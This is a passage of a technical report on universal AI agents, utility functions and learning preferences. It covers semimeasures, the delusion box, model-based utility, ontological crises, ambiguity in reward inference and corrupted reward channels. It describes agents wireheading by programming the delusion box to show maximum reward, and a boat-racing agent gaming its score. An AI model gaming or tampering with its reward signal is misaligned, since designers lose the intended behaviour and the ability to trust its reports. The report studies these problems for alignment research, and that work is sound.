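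The designer must still choose the utility function. Wyeth considers choosing one aligned with human values roughly equivalent to the whole AI alignment problem. Wyeth credits AIXI only with separating that problem, to some extent, from the problem of learning about the world. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a short summary of the joint paper, Wyeth does not expect a safe and useful function to be easy to write down.

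### Beliefs that do not add up to one

The proof of convergence could ignore the probability lost when some programs stop producing percepts, but this loss matters for general utility functions. A distribution that loses probability in this way is called a semimeasure. If a history has probability 0.5 and its possible continuations have probabilities 0.3 and 0.15, the missing 0.05 is the semimeasure loss at that point. The programs responsible cannot be removed, because no algorithm can determine which programs define proper probability distributions.

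An agent that adds up rewards can treat a stopped program as one that gives no further reward. A general utility function has no such default, so someone has to decide what value to assign to a history that breaks off. Wyeth and Hutter compare two ways of doing this.

The usual interpretation is that the missing probability is the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter prove that each semimeasure corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over both finite and infinite histories. In that distribution, the probability that a history ends at a given point equals the probability missing at that point. Expected utility is then an ordinary average, provided the designer also assigns utilities to finite histories.

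They know of no strong argument that the lost probability tends to match a real chance of death, since a program may just have failed to make a prediction. So they also consider treating the lost probability as ignorance. The agent then uses a set of probability distributions, each spreading the lost probability differently over the possible continuations. It evaluates a policy with a Choquet integral, a form of averaging for non-additive probabilities. For a bounded utility function, this equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set. In effect, the agent values a history that breaks off as if the worst possible continuation had followed.

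The choice can change what the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment in which action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each use of action 2 has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. A reward at step t is multiplied by 2⁻ᵗ.

| Policy | Value if stopping is death | Value if stopping is ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
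| always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

An agent that always takes action 2 survives step t with probability 2⁻ᵗ. If stopping means death, the agent's value is the sum of 2 × 2⁻ᵗ × 2⁻ᵗ over all steps, which is 2/3. If stopping means ignorance, even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step, because the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. This guarantees a value of 1, and the extra reward of 1 for each step the agent survives adds 1/3, for a total of 4/3. The agent therefore prefers action 1 if stopping means death and action 2 if it means ignorance.

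If 0 were also a possible reward, the worst continuation would give zero reward and the two columns would match. Wyeth and Hutter prove in general that when rewards are non-negative and can be zero, the Choquet integral of the discounted rewards equals AIXI's standard value. Their pessimistic agent therefore includes the original AIXI as a special case.

### When a best policy exists

Some utility functions have no best policy. Suppose an agent is rewarded only the first time it takes action 1, and the reward at step t is 1 − 1/t. Without discounting, first taking action 1 at step 10 earns 0.9, and waiting until step 100 earns 0.99. The agent can always earn more by waiting one more step, but it earns nothing if it waits forever.

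Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous. This means that for every infinite history, the lowest and highest utilities among the histories that share its first n steps both approach that history's own utility as n grows. The example violates this condition at the history in which the agent waits forever. That history has utility 0, but for every n, some histories that share its first n steps have utilities close to 1. An optimal policy always exists when the utility function is continuous.

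They also ask how far a computer could approximate the agent. A quantity is lower semicomputable if an algorithm can produce rising lower bounds that converge to it, even if there is no way to tell how close they are at any point. If the utility function is non-negative and lower semicomputable, so is the value of the best policy when the agent treats stopping as ignorance. On the death interpretation, this can fail if rewards can be negative, because the algorithm's estimate of a history's probability rises as it runs, and each increase lowers the total if the reward is negative. Even where the result holds, it does not make the agent computable, because rising lower bounds on the values of two actions may not be enough to determine which action is better.

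Utility functions with no upper bound cause a more basic problem. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) considers an agent that gives every computable environment a positive probability, with a computable lower bound on each. The agent's utility depends on its percept sequence, and for any number, an algorithm can find percepts that guarantee utility above that number. The expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower bound, expected utility is undefined for every policy, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

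The proof uses the fact that short programs can specify enormous numbers. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each n there is an environment that reproduces the history so far, runs the program that outputs B(n), and then delivers percepts worth at least that much. The environment's probability shrinks no faster than some computable function of n. Its utility times its probability is therefore at least 1 for infinitely many n, and a sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge. Choosing a utility function that grows very slowly does not help, because B grows fast enough to offset this. More evidence does not help either, because all these environments fit the evidence. An earlier paper by de Blanc, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), similarly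 concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

de Blanc suggests a bounded utility function as perhaps the simplest remedy, and mentions smaller classes of environments and uncomputable utility functions as alternatives. The agent of Wyeth and Hutter has the simple remedy built in. With finitely many actions and percepts, every continuous utility function on histories is bounded. A designer who wants each additional life saved to count as much as the one before, without limit, cannot express that goal in their framework.

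### The delusion box

de Blanc regards the dependence on percepts as perhaps the most questionable assumption of the 2009 paper. It is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of family and friends, and not about the family and friends themselves. An agent for which the two come apart has a reason to change its perceptions.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) study this possibility with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the environment and the agent's senses. Every action has two parts, an act in the world and a program for the box. The box applies the program to whatever the environment sends back, and the agent receives the result. At first the box passes everything through unchanged.

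An agent that maximizes reward will program the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Trying the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes the agent gets the maximum reward at every step if there is no box. Trying the box is therefore better when P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.5, the threshold is 2/3, which an agent can pass by exploring and finding out how the box works.

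Ring and Orseau reach the same conclusion for an agent whose utility function tests whether its observations satisfy some goal. That agent programs the box to show the shortest series of observations that passes the test. An agent that tries to predict its percepts makes the box produce something easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because the box hides the part of the world that the agent has most to learn about. Ring and Orseau support these results with arguments, few of which are complete proofs. They also give the agent unusually free control over its senses, though they think an intelligent agent in the real world would probably find some shortcut of this kind.

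None of the agents that use the box has learned anything false. The reward-maximizer knows that the box exists and what it does, and it correctly predicts the rewards that follow. Ring and Orseau say that, from its own perspective, the agent is just doing its job. Hutter's position therefore still holds as a claim about what the agent needs to know, but the agent may stop doing what its designer built it for.

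A utility function over histories can penalize tampering with the agent's senses only if the designer knows in advance which actions alter them. A history includes the agent's actions, so the designer could give zero utility to every history in which the agent reprograms the box. But in an unfamiliar environment, any sequence of actions might alter the agent's senses, for example by covering the camera.

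Even if the designer knows all such actions, no function of the history can give the correct utility in every world. In the ±1 corridor, the agent steps left, right and right, and receives rewards of −1, −1 and +1. The hidden utilities of those steps add up to −1 if the channel is faithful and to +1 if it reverses the sign. A function of the history gives this history a single number, so the designer has to choose which world to assume when writing the function.

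### Utility over a learned model

Hibbard proposes to avoid the delusion box by basing utility on the world as the agent understands it. He observes that people often judge this way. His dogs are out of sight, but he is confident they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about the dogs in that mental picture. A two-hour film may occupy his senses without changing his beliefs about them.

The agent follows this pattern in two steps. It first finds the single program q that best explains its history, which is the one that maximizes the program's prior probability times the probability it gives to the history. It then evaluates the history by averaging over what the hidden states may have been according to that program:

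u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z), summed over possible sequences z of hidden states.

Here h is the history and u_q is a utility function that can refer to the hidden states of q. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (Hibbard, 2012) shows that a computer can find the best program if the candidates are finite programs that may use chance. A program that lists the observations always fits them perfectly. Any program longer than this one has too low a prior probability to beat it, so the search has to cover only a finite number of programs.

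Hibbard's main example has three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The variable s becomes true if exactly one of r and v was true, and false otherwise, except that with probability 0.01 it takes the opposite value. The agent sees s and v but never r. It can also overwrite what it sees with values it chooses, which gives it a simple delusion box. It earns a utility of 1 whenever one of its action variables matches r.

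The visible pair usually repeats a cycle of seven steps, longer than two true-or-false variables could generate alone, so the agent infers that something else exists. Once it has learned the rules, it can match r every time, because r repeats the value that s had one step earlier. If it overwrites its observations, it misses the occasional reversals of s and its guesses get worse. With Hibbard's probabilities, a guess made after 70 steps of overwritten observations would be right only about 72 per cent of the time. The agent expects this, so it does not overwrite its observations.

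This improves on the reward-maximizer, because the agent gains nothing by fooling itself. Hibbard acknowledges that such examples do not prove the result for any broad class of agents. In both papers he also notes an exception for deterministic environments. An agent that has fully learned such an environment can predict the environment's state without observing it, so it no longer has this reason to keep its observations accurate.

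The design also needs a way to specify which part of an unknown model the utility is about. In the example, the designer specifies "the environment variable that is not observed" and relies on the learned model to contain exactly one. A more realistic specification might be that a person named John Smith is healthy, with descriptions and images to help the agent find him in its model. If nothing matches, or several things do, the agent may fail. Hibbard distinguishes environments the designer knows completely, such as chess, from those the designer knows in part, such as the physical world, and those the designer knows nothing about. He considers a model-based utility function impossible for the last kind, and says the approach "will not work with arbitrary environments". Universal induction, by contrast, is of interest because of the claim that it works in all computable environments.

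The model must also be accurate. Hibbard concedes this in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, but argues that an agent with an inaccurate model will run into simpler problems first. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This reply works for errors that show up in experience, as this one would, but it does not cover two models that agree about every possible experience and disagree about hidden states.

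### Programs with different states

AIXI averages over many programs instead of selecting one, and these programs have no common set of states on which a designer could define a single utility function. A model-based version would therefore need a separate function u_q for each program. One program for the corridor might store the number of the current cell. Another might store only the list of past actions and compute each percept from it. A third might simulate the atoms of the walls. "The agent is in the middle cell" directly describes a state of the first program, but the designer would have to work out what it means for the other two.

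The problem also arises for Hibbard's agent whenever new evidence makes a different program the most probable. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that the utility function must depend on the entire history because the model does. de Blanc calls such a change of model an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states an agent uses to describe its world. An agent built on classical physics might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum theory that does not treat atoms as fundamental, its goal may refer to nothing in the new theory.

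de Blanc proposes translating the goal with a map from the states of the new model to those of the old. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states to which it corresponds. To find the map, de Blanc looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model imitate the other's transitions and percepts as closely as possible. Relative entropy, the quantity that measured prediction errors in the proof of convergence, measures how far they fall short.

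In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best of ten computer searches matched each end of the new corridor with the corresponding end of the old one, the second cell with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It divided the middle cell about equally between the old second and third. The translated goal is still to stand at the right-hand end, as one would hope.

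If the agent's goal had instead been to stand in the third cell from the left, the same map would give the fourth cell a utility of 1 and the new third cell a utility of about 0.5, so the agent would go to the cell next to the right-hand end. The two models contain no information about whether the designer meant "third from the left" or "next to the right-hand end", so the method settles that question without evidence. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and as intractable for large models, and offers it as a starting point.

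A designer could avoid translation by scoring each program as a whole, together with the agent's actions in it. The scoring function would have to assign a value to every computable world, including worlds whose workings nobody has thought about.

### Equivalent models with opposite goals

The difficulty remains even when two programs have the same kinds of states. Suppose the hidden variable r in Hibbard's example is a lamp behind a wall, and the designer wants the agent's action to match it, "true" for lit and "false" for dark. In Hibbard's program, the lamp copies the previous value of s, while in a second program it takes the opposite of that value. To compensate, v in the second program takes the opposite of the lamp's previous state, and the probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 in the rule for s swap. Both programs give the same probability to every series of observations, whatever the agent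 does, and in both the lamp is the only variable the agent cannot see.

If the second program is true, an agent that believes the first will choose the wrong action at every step while calculating a utility of 1 each time. It will still refuse to overwrite its observations, because it wants to know the state of the lamp, but it will never discover its error from them. De Blanc's translation would not help, because it matches states by their transitions and percepts. It would match "lit" in one program with "dark" in the other and leave the agent's behaviour unchanged.

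The formula for u(h) therefore depends on the true dynamics, including the part that no percept reveals. Hibbard's agent picks the program with the highest product of prior probability and fit to the history. The two programs fit every history equally well, so the agent's choice between them depends only on the prior. Hibbard's prior favours short programs, and the second program is longer by two negations. His argument that the agent will learn the right model amounts to a claim that no shorter program explains what the agent sees.

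## Whether simplicity can choose among equivalent explanations

Most people, like Hibbard's agent, would probably believe the shorter of the two programs for the lamp. If the shorter of two equivalent explanations were usually the true one, a prior that favours short programs would let an agent learn a hidden utility function. The data would narrow the hypotheses to one group of equivalent pairs, and the prior would usually pick the right pair from it.

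### The case for favouring short programs

Anyone who learns from data needs some preference of this kind. In an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, every emerald examined so far fits the theory that all emeralds are green, but also the theory that emeralds are green if examined before the year 2100 and blue otherwise. Infinitely many such theories fit any finite set of observations, and a learner that treated them all alike could predict nothing. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes the same lesson from machine learning, where every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, which make it succeed in some circumstances and fail in others.

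People also rely on simplicity when no observation could decide between two explanations. Bertrand Russell pointed out that the world could have begun five minutes ago, complete with fossils and people who remember a past. No evidence contradicts this, yet hardly anyone believes it. A defender of simplicity can argue that a reversed utility function with a reversed reward channel should be taken no more seriously.

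In prediction, a counting argument gives a further reason to trust short rules. Suppose a learner considers every rule of at most 20 bits for labelling examples, about two million rules in all, and keeps one that labels 300 random examples correctly. A rule that is wrong in more than a tenth of all cases has a probability below 0.9³⁰⁰ of labelling all 300 correctly, so the chance that any such rule passes is below 1 in 25 million. If the learner also allows rules of 1,000 bits, the calculation no longer gives any assurance, because with so many rules a bad one could easily pass by luck. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, defend learning methods based on this idea against Daniel Herrmann's claim that methods favouring the most complex hypotheses would be equally efficient. They regard Occam algorithms as a pragmatic base for practical methods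 rather than a failed attempt to justify Occam's razor.

The counting argument bounds a rule's errors on further examples. Two equivalent pairs of utility and dynamics make the same errors on every example, so the argument gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity contributes much even to prediction. The Solomonoff predictor succeeds because of dominance, which does not require weights to fall with program length. Its success is therefore weak evidence that short programs tend to be true, and no reason to choose the shorter of two programs that make the same predictions.

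### A machine that reverses every utility

With enough data, the choice of universal machine has little effect on predictions. But a simple construction shows that it can still affect inferences about hidden utilities, no matter how much data there is.

Let U be a universal machine whose programs describe utility-dynamics pairs. Let V be a machine that runs each program as U does, then reverses the sign of the resulting utility function and makes the dynamics reverse the sign of any utility they take as input. The two changes cancel, so the reversed pair produces the same percepts as the original. If a pair has a program of some length on U, the reversed pair has a program of the same length on V. V can describe every pair that U can, because reversing a pair twice restores it.

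As before, the rewards in the corridor's right-hand cell can be explained by a utility of +1 with a tenth of the rewards reversed, or by a utility of −1 with nine tenths reversed. Suppose the shortest programs for these pairs are 20 and 23 bits long on U, and 23 and 20 bits long on V. The table shows what happens to the odds in favour of +1 when ten visits to the cell bring nine rewards of +1 and one of −1. For comparison, it includes an agent that knows the channel reverses a tenth of the rewards.

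| What the agent knows about the channel | Prior odds for +1 | Odds after ten visits |
|---|---|---|
| it reverses a tenth of the rewards | 8 to 1 | 344 million to 1 |
| it reverses a tenth of the rewards | 1 to 8 | 5.4 million to 1 |
| it reverses either a tenth or nine tenths (machine U) | 8 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| it reverses either a tenth or nine tenths (machine V) | 1 to 8 | 1 to 8 |

When the agent knows the channel, it becomes nearly certain of the right answer from either starting point. Even if a badly chosen machine set the prior odds at 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 against the truth, about 394 visits would bring them to even on average. In the last two rows the odds never change, so an agent built on U seeks the right-hand cell and an agent built on V avoids it.

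Each pair is equivalent to its twin, so the mixtures for U and V assign the same probability to every percept from the first step. If one agent used the mixture for U and another used the mixture for V, no observation could settle their disagreement about utility.

The invariance theorem does not help, because it only limits how much a change of machine can alter a program's length. If the instruction to reverse a pair takes three bits, a pair and its twin differ in length by at most three bits on U, but changing from U to V can also shift either length by three bits. The shift can therefore be as large as the difference that was supposed to decide between them. Sterkenburg adds that if one first fixes a sequence and then chooses two machines, the difference between the sequence's complexities on them "can be literally anything".

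The objection that V is contrived and U is natural needs a precise definition of a natural machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an unsuccessful attempt by Markus Müller to provide one. Müller set the probability that one machine simulates another according to the length of the interpreter required, and looked for a stationary distribution over machines, but none exists. One could instead accept only machines with short interpreters to and from some reference machine, but Leike and Hutter point out that this moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. It would also fail to separate U from V, since each can imitate the other with a few extra bits. A designer who prefers U because reward channels usually report utility the right way round may well be right, but is relying on an assumption about reward channels rather than on simplicity.

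### Bad priors that exploration can correct

Leike and Hutter's main results concern another way in which the choice of machine can do lasting harm. Their agent is the ordinary AIXI.

For any computable policy, such as always stepping left, one can construct an environment that gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from the policy. Until then, the environment produces percepts with the same probabilities as the ordinary universal mixture. A universal prior called the dogmatic prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small positive number.

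While the agent obeys, both components predict the same percepts, so the odds between them stay at 1 to ε. If ε is 0.1, the agent remains 10/11 certain that disobedience leads to permanent zero reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, disobeying is worth at most 1/11, so the agent obeys as long as it expects more than 0.1 from obeying. In a task that rewards correct predictions of bits, a prior of this kind can keep AIXI following a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, which is worse than random guessing. With ε at 0.1, the machine that defines this prior needs only four extra bits to run any program written for the ordinary machine.

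They also construct an indifference prior for agents with a finite lifetime of m steps. When there are two possible actions, the first m bits of each program determine the steps at which the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one. Averaging over all programs cancels any connection between actions and percepts, so every policy looks equally good to the agent.

The constant odds under the dogmatic prior resemble those between equivalent pairs, but the two environments are not equivalent. They agree only while the agent obeys. If it disobeyed once and then received any reward above zero, it would know that it was not in the punishing environment. Leike and Hutter therefore blame a lack of exploration. They cite BayesExp, an agent that adds exploration to Bayesian planning and whose value converges on average to the best possible, whichever machine defines its prior. To achieve this,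 it takes actions that it knows are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. Leike also proves that, in environments that always allow recovery from mistakes, the average reward per step that a Thompson sampling agent loses through ignorance tends to zero. But no amount of exploration can help an agent that is unsure whether its rewards are reversed.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward function

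The most thorough test of whether simplicity can choose between equivalent hypotheses concerns what people want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) consider an observer who tries to infer a person's goals from their actions. They call the goal a reward function, which assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state. Because the observer cannot see this function, it corresponds to a utility function in this report, not to a reward signal.

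People do not always act in their own interest, so Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. To separate this problem from ordinary learning, they assume the observer already knows the person's policy in every state and how the world responds to actions, so the observer can learn nothing from further observation.

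Their first theorem has two parts. For every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. And if a planner can produce a given policy, some reward function makes it do so. The first part is easy to prove with an "indifferent" planner, which outputs the given policy whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. The probability of a policy given a reward function is an average over planners, so it is undefined until somebody supplies a probability for each planner.

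Most results of this kind disappear once the learner favours simple hypotheses. To test whether this one does, Mindermann and Armstrong construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy. The table applies them to a person in the corridor who steps right in every cell, and adds the explanation most observers would give.

| Pair | What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| indifferent planner, zero reward | nothing | steps right regardless of any goal |
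| greedy planner, reward for following the policy | to step right, in every cell | takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| anti-greedy planner, penalty for following the policy | to avoid stepping right | takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| intended pair | to be in the right-hand cell | plans a route there |

All four pairs produce the same behaviour, and the degenerate ones need little more code than the shortest compatible pair. The shortest program for any compatible pair can generate the policy by applying its planner to its reward function. A few more instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair. The indifferent planner just repeats the policy. The greedy planner needs a loop that compares the available actions, and a reward function that returns 1 for the action the policy takes and 0 for the others. The anti-greedy pair adds two minus signs.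 Mindermann and Armstrong call a programming language c-reasonable if none of these constructions adds more than c bits. If c is 50 and the shortest program has 10,000 bits, each degenerate pair has a program of at most 10,050 bits.

The same reasoning applies when both the planner and the reward function are reversed. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), where −p produces for any reward function the behaviour that p produces for its negative. In a c-reasonable language the lengths of the two pairs differ by at most c bits, so simplicity barely helps to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

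### Could the intended pair be the shortest?

These proofs show that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length, but not that the intended pair is far from it. If the intended pair were the shortest, at 10,000 bits, and the degenerate pairs needed 10,050, the universal prior would favour the intended pair over each of them by 2⁵⁰ to 1, or about a million billion to one.

Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that the intended pair is much longer than the minimum, and they argue for this informally. A complete account of a person's biases must specify a great deal of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about rationality also vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people disagree about which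 answers to a well-known decision puzzle are rational, sometimes changing their minds after hearing an argument. A particular reasonable pair would therefore contain information about whoever chose it, as well as the information in the policy. Philosophers and economists have also long tried to derive people's goals from their behaviour, but nobody has found a simple method.

In 2019 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the intended pair could still be the simplest way to generate the policy, a claim Kokotajlo calls the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. Something can be very complex and still be the simplest way to produce a complex result. Any way of generating a policy contains more information than the policy itself, since several programs could have generated it. Physicists have also searched for a long time without finding a complete theory.

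Kokotajlo adds that the argument would prove too much, because if degenerate splits undermine Occam's razor for preferences, they should also undermine it for physics. One can split the history of the universe into initial conditions and laws, much as one splits behaviour into rewards and a planner. That split also has degenerate versions, such as empty initial conditions with a "law" that lists every event.

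A standard fact about Kolmogorov complexity shows where the two sides disagree. Up to a small constant,

K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π*),

where π* is the shortest program for the policy and the last term is the number of bits needed to get from that program to the pair. For the degenerate pairs, this term is small. The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis requires it to be small for the intended pair too, as it would be if the shortest program for a person's behaviour already contained a planner and a reward function as separate parts. Mindermann and Armstrong's evidence bears on this term only indirectly. They observe that the degenerate pairs imply trivial patterns of error, whereas the intended pair specifies how far the person falls short in each state. Either a short program can compute this pattern from π*, or the intended pair is longer than its rivals. Nobody has found such a program, which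 is some evidence for their conjecture but far from a proof. Kokotajlo, too, suspects that Occam's razor is insufficient, partly because the simplest program for human behaviour may have many parts that do not divide into a planner and a reward function.

The comparison with physics only partly holds. Physicists see the same laws act under many different starting conditions and can create new conditions by experiment, so a theory that only lists past events soon fails to predict new ones. An observer of one person sees the planner act on only one reward function. Kokotajlo also objects that any theory has a twin with two cancelling negations, and that scientists ignore such twins without trouble. They can because the twin makes the same predictions, so a physicist who believed it would lose nothing. But an observer who accepted (−p, −R) and tried to help the person would work against everything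 the person wanted. Even if the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is true, the reversed pair is only a few bits longer, and on a machine like V it would be shorter.

Another suggestion is to penalize slow programs as well as long ones. The preprint *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) considers two such measures in an appendix. One adds a program's running time to its length, and the other adds the logarithm of the running time. The pair with the indifferent planner still has low complexity under both, because running it takes hardly longer than running the policy. The greedy planner is slower, since it has to run the policy once for every available action. But a planner that can read its reward function's source code can detect the policy inside it and run that policy just once. These arguments again show that the degenerate pairs are close to the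 minimum, but not how far from it the intended pair is.

### From human behaviour to reward signals

Mindermann and Armstrong's construction also applies to an agent that learns from rewards, with the environment in place of the policy, if the agent already knows the environment completely. Running any compatible utility-dynamics pair reproduces the environment, so the shortest such pair also provides a short program for the environment. A few more instructions turn this program into a pair whose utility is zero everywhere, equal to the reward signal, or the negative of the reward signal. In a c-reasonable language, with c now covering these constructions, each of these three pairs is at most c bits longer than the shortest compatible pair.

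No theorem settles whether the shortest pair would equate utility with the reward signal, so the answer has to be inferred. The zero function may well be shorter, but it adds the same amount to every action's score and so has no effect on what the agent does. Among the utility functions that do affect the agent's choices, the reward signal is a strong candidate, because the dynamics already compute the reward and the utility function only has to point to it. An agent with this prior would then behave much like AIXI. In the city whose residents state their preferences in a web form, it would value approving entries, whoever typed them. Suppose that, once a program describes the city, pointing to the entries takes 10 bits and describing what the residents want takes 1,000. The prior odds against the residents' true utility function are then 2⁹⁹⁰ to 1, and if the two pairs are equivalent, no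 observation can change those odds.

This inference may fail for two reasons. First, other quantities, such as the brightness of the camera image, may be as easy to point to as the reward, and which of them is simplest depends on the machine. Second, a program that predicts what the residents do may already represent what they want, so pointing to that representation could take only slightly more bits than pointing to the form. This is the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis applied to a city instead of a person.

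### What further assumptions would have to add

People constantly judge what others want and when others make mistakes, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they did not learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They hope that a few minimal assumptions would let an observer infer the rest from enough data.

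Some useful assumptions are very short. Assuming that people get what they want more often than they would by acting at random may be enough to exclude the reversed pair. This resembles the assumption that a reward channel reverses fewer than half of the rewards. The degenerate pairs are harder to exclude. One could forbid the three in the table by name, or require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. In the preprint's counterexample, a simple rule divides the states into two groups and uses the indifferent planner in one group and the greedy planner in the other. The complexity of the resulting pair can be split between planner and reward function in any proportion. In general, if the intended pair is n bits longer than the shortest compatible pair, the added assumptions must shift the odds by a factor of 2ⁿ just to make the two equally probable.

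Evidence about how a person thinks could help choose between equivalent explanations. In the preprint's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has two particular cards, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have estimated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have estimated from his confidence that she will probably lose. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites, and both lead her to call. Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure could tell them apart by checking whether it calls when the estimated chance of winning is above or below one half. This helps only if the quantity labelled as the chance of winning is an estimate of that chance. A human brain has no labels, so somebody would have to establish what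 each part represents.

Armstrong's later post *preferences as an instinctive stance* explains why better prediction does not supply the missing assumptions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that people ascribe beliefs and desires to each other to predict behaviour. Armstrong instead wants to find out what people prefer so that someone can satisfy those preferences. An observer who can already predict everything a person will do still has to choose a pair for that purpose, and accurate predictions do not help with the choice.

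*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that a preference for simplicity is insufficient in general and proposes adding data on behaviour in tasks whose rewards are already known. Its method learns from these examples how to infer rewards from behaviour. The observer then sees how the planner behaves under many reward functions, but someone has to know the true rewards in those tasks by other means.

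## What the ambiguity costs an agent that must act

An agent can be wrong about utility forever and still choose well, because ambiguity does harm only when the best action differs between hypotheses that fit the same data. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) measures this harm for an agent that always knows its current state and can learn how its actions change that state, but cannot check whether its rewards are true.

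### A model of corrupted rewards

Their model extends the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It has finitely many states, and the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A corrupt reward Markov decision process gives each state s two rewards. The true reward Ṙ(s), a number between 0 and 1, is the utility of being in that state. The agent never sees it, and receives the observed reward instead:

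R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

The corruption function C models the reward channel. In states where the channel is accurate, C_s returns the true reward unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In that state, C_s returns the maximum reward, 1, whatever the true reward is.

Ordinary sensor noise averages out over many visits, but the shower shows a 1 every time. The same thing happened to a real agent that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game. It circled in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly for a high score, and lost every race.

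Regret measures how much true reward an agent misses. Let G(π) be the expected total true reward of policy π over t steps in a given environment. The regret of π is the highest G that any policy can achieve in that environment, minus G(π). This compares π with a policy that knows the environment, including its true rewards. The worst-case regret of π over a class of environments is its largest regret in any of them.

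### Any policy can lose half of what is at stake

Everitt and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem for classes that contain every true reward function and every corruption function. The possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so 1 − r is a possible reward whenever r is. Under these conditions, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof starts by reversing an environment. Each true reward Ṙ(s) becomes 1 − Ṙ(s), and the new corruption function subtracts its input from 1 before applying the original function. The two environments are observationally equivalent, like the faithful and reversed pairs in the corridor, so under any policy each history has the same probability in both.

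The true totals differ, however. Each step that is worth r in the original is worth 1 − r in the reversed environment, so a policy that earns G(π) in one earns t − G(π) in the other. Let M be the highest total that any policy can earn in the original, and m the lowest. The regret of π there is M − G(π). In the reversed environment the best possible total is t − m, so the regret of π is

(t − m) − (t − G(π)) = G(π) − m.

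For any policy, the two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is also the largest regret any policy can have in the original environment. Applying the argument to the environment where M − m is largest proves the theorem.

The robot's choice between standing in the shower and baking cakes illustrates the proof. The robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.8 when baking. In one world, the shower's reward is corrupt and baking's is true, and in the other, the reverse holds.

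| Policy | True reward per step if the shower is worth 0 and baking 0.8 | True reward per step if the shower is worth 1 and baking 0.2 | Regret per step in the two worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| stand in the shower | 0 | 1 | 0.8 and 0 |
| bake | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 and 0.8 |
| toss a coin each step | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.4 |

Each policy's regrets in the two worlds add up to 0.8, so no policy can have a worst-case regret below 0.4. Flipping a coin halves the worst case to that minimum.

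With more than two states, the loss can exceed half. Suppose the agent can move between any of n states in one step, and all of them show the same observed reward. Consider n worlds, in each of which a different state has a true reward of 1 and all the others have 0. The agent's history is the same in every world, and the shares of time it spends in the n states add up to 1. In at least one world, it therefore spends at most 1/n of its time in the valuable state, so its regret per step is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.99 for 100 states. An agent that picks states uniformly at random does no worse than this in any of the worlds, which supports the remark by Everitt and colleagues that no agent can outperform a random one without some assumption about the corruption.

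### A few corrupt states are enough

Real reward channels are mostly right, and most environments offer more than one way to do well. Everitt and colleagues therefore ask what happens if the agent knows both of these things. They assume that the designers have made some states safe, so that rewards there are always true, and that at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, with three properties:

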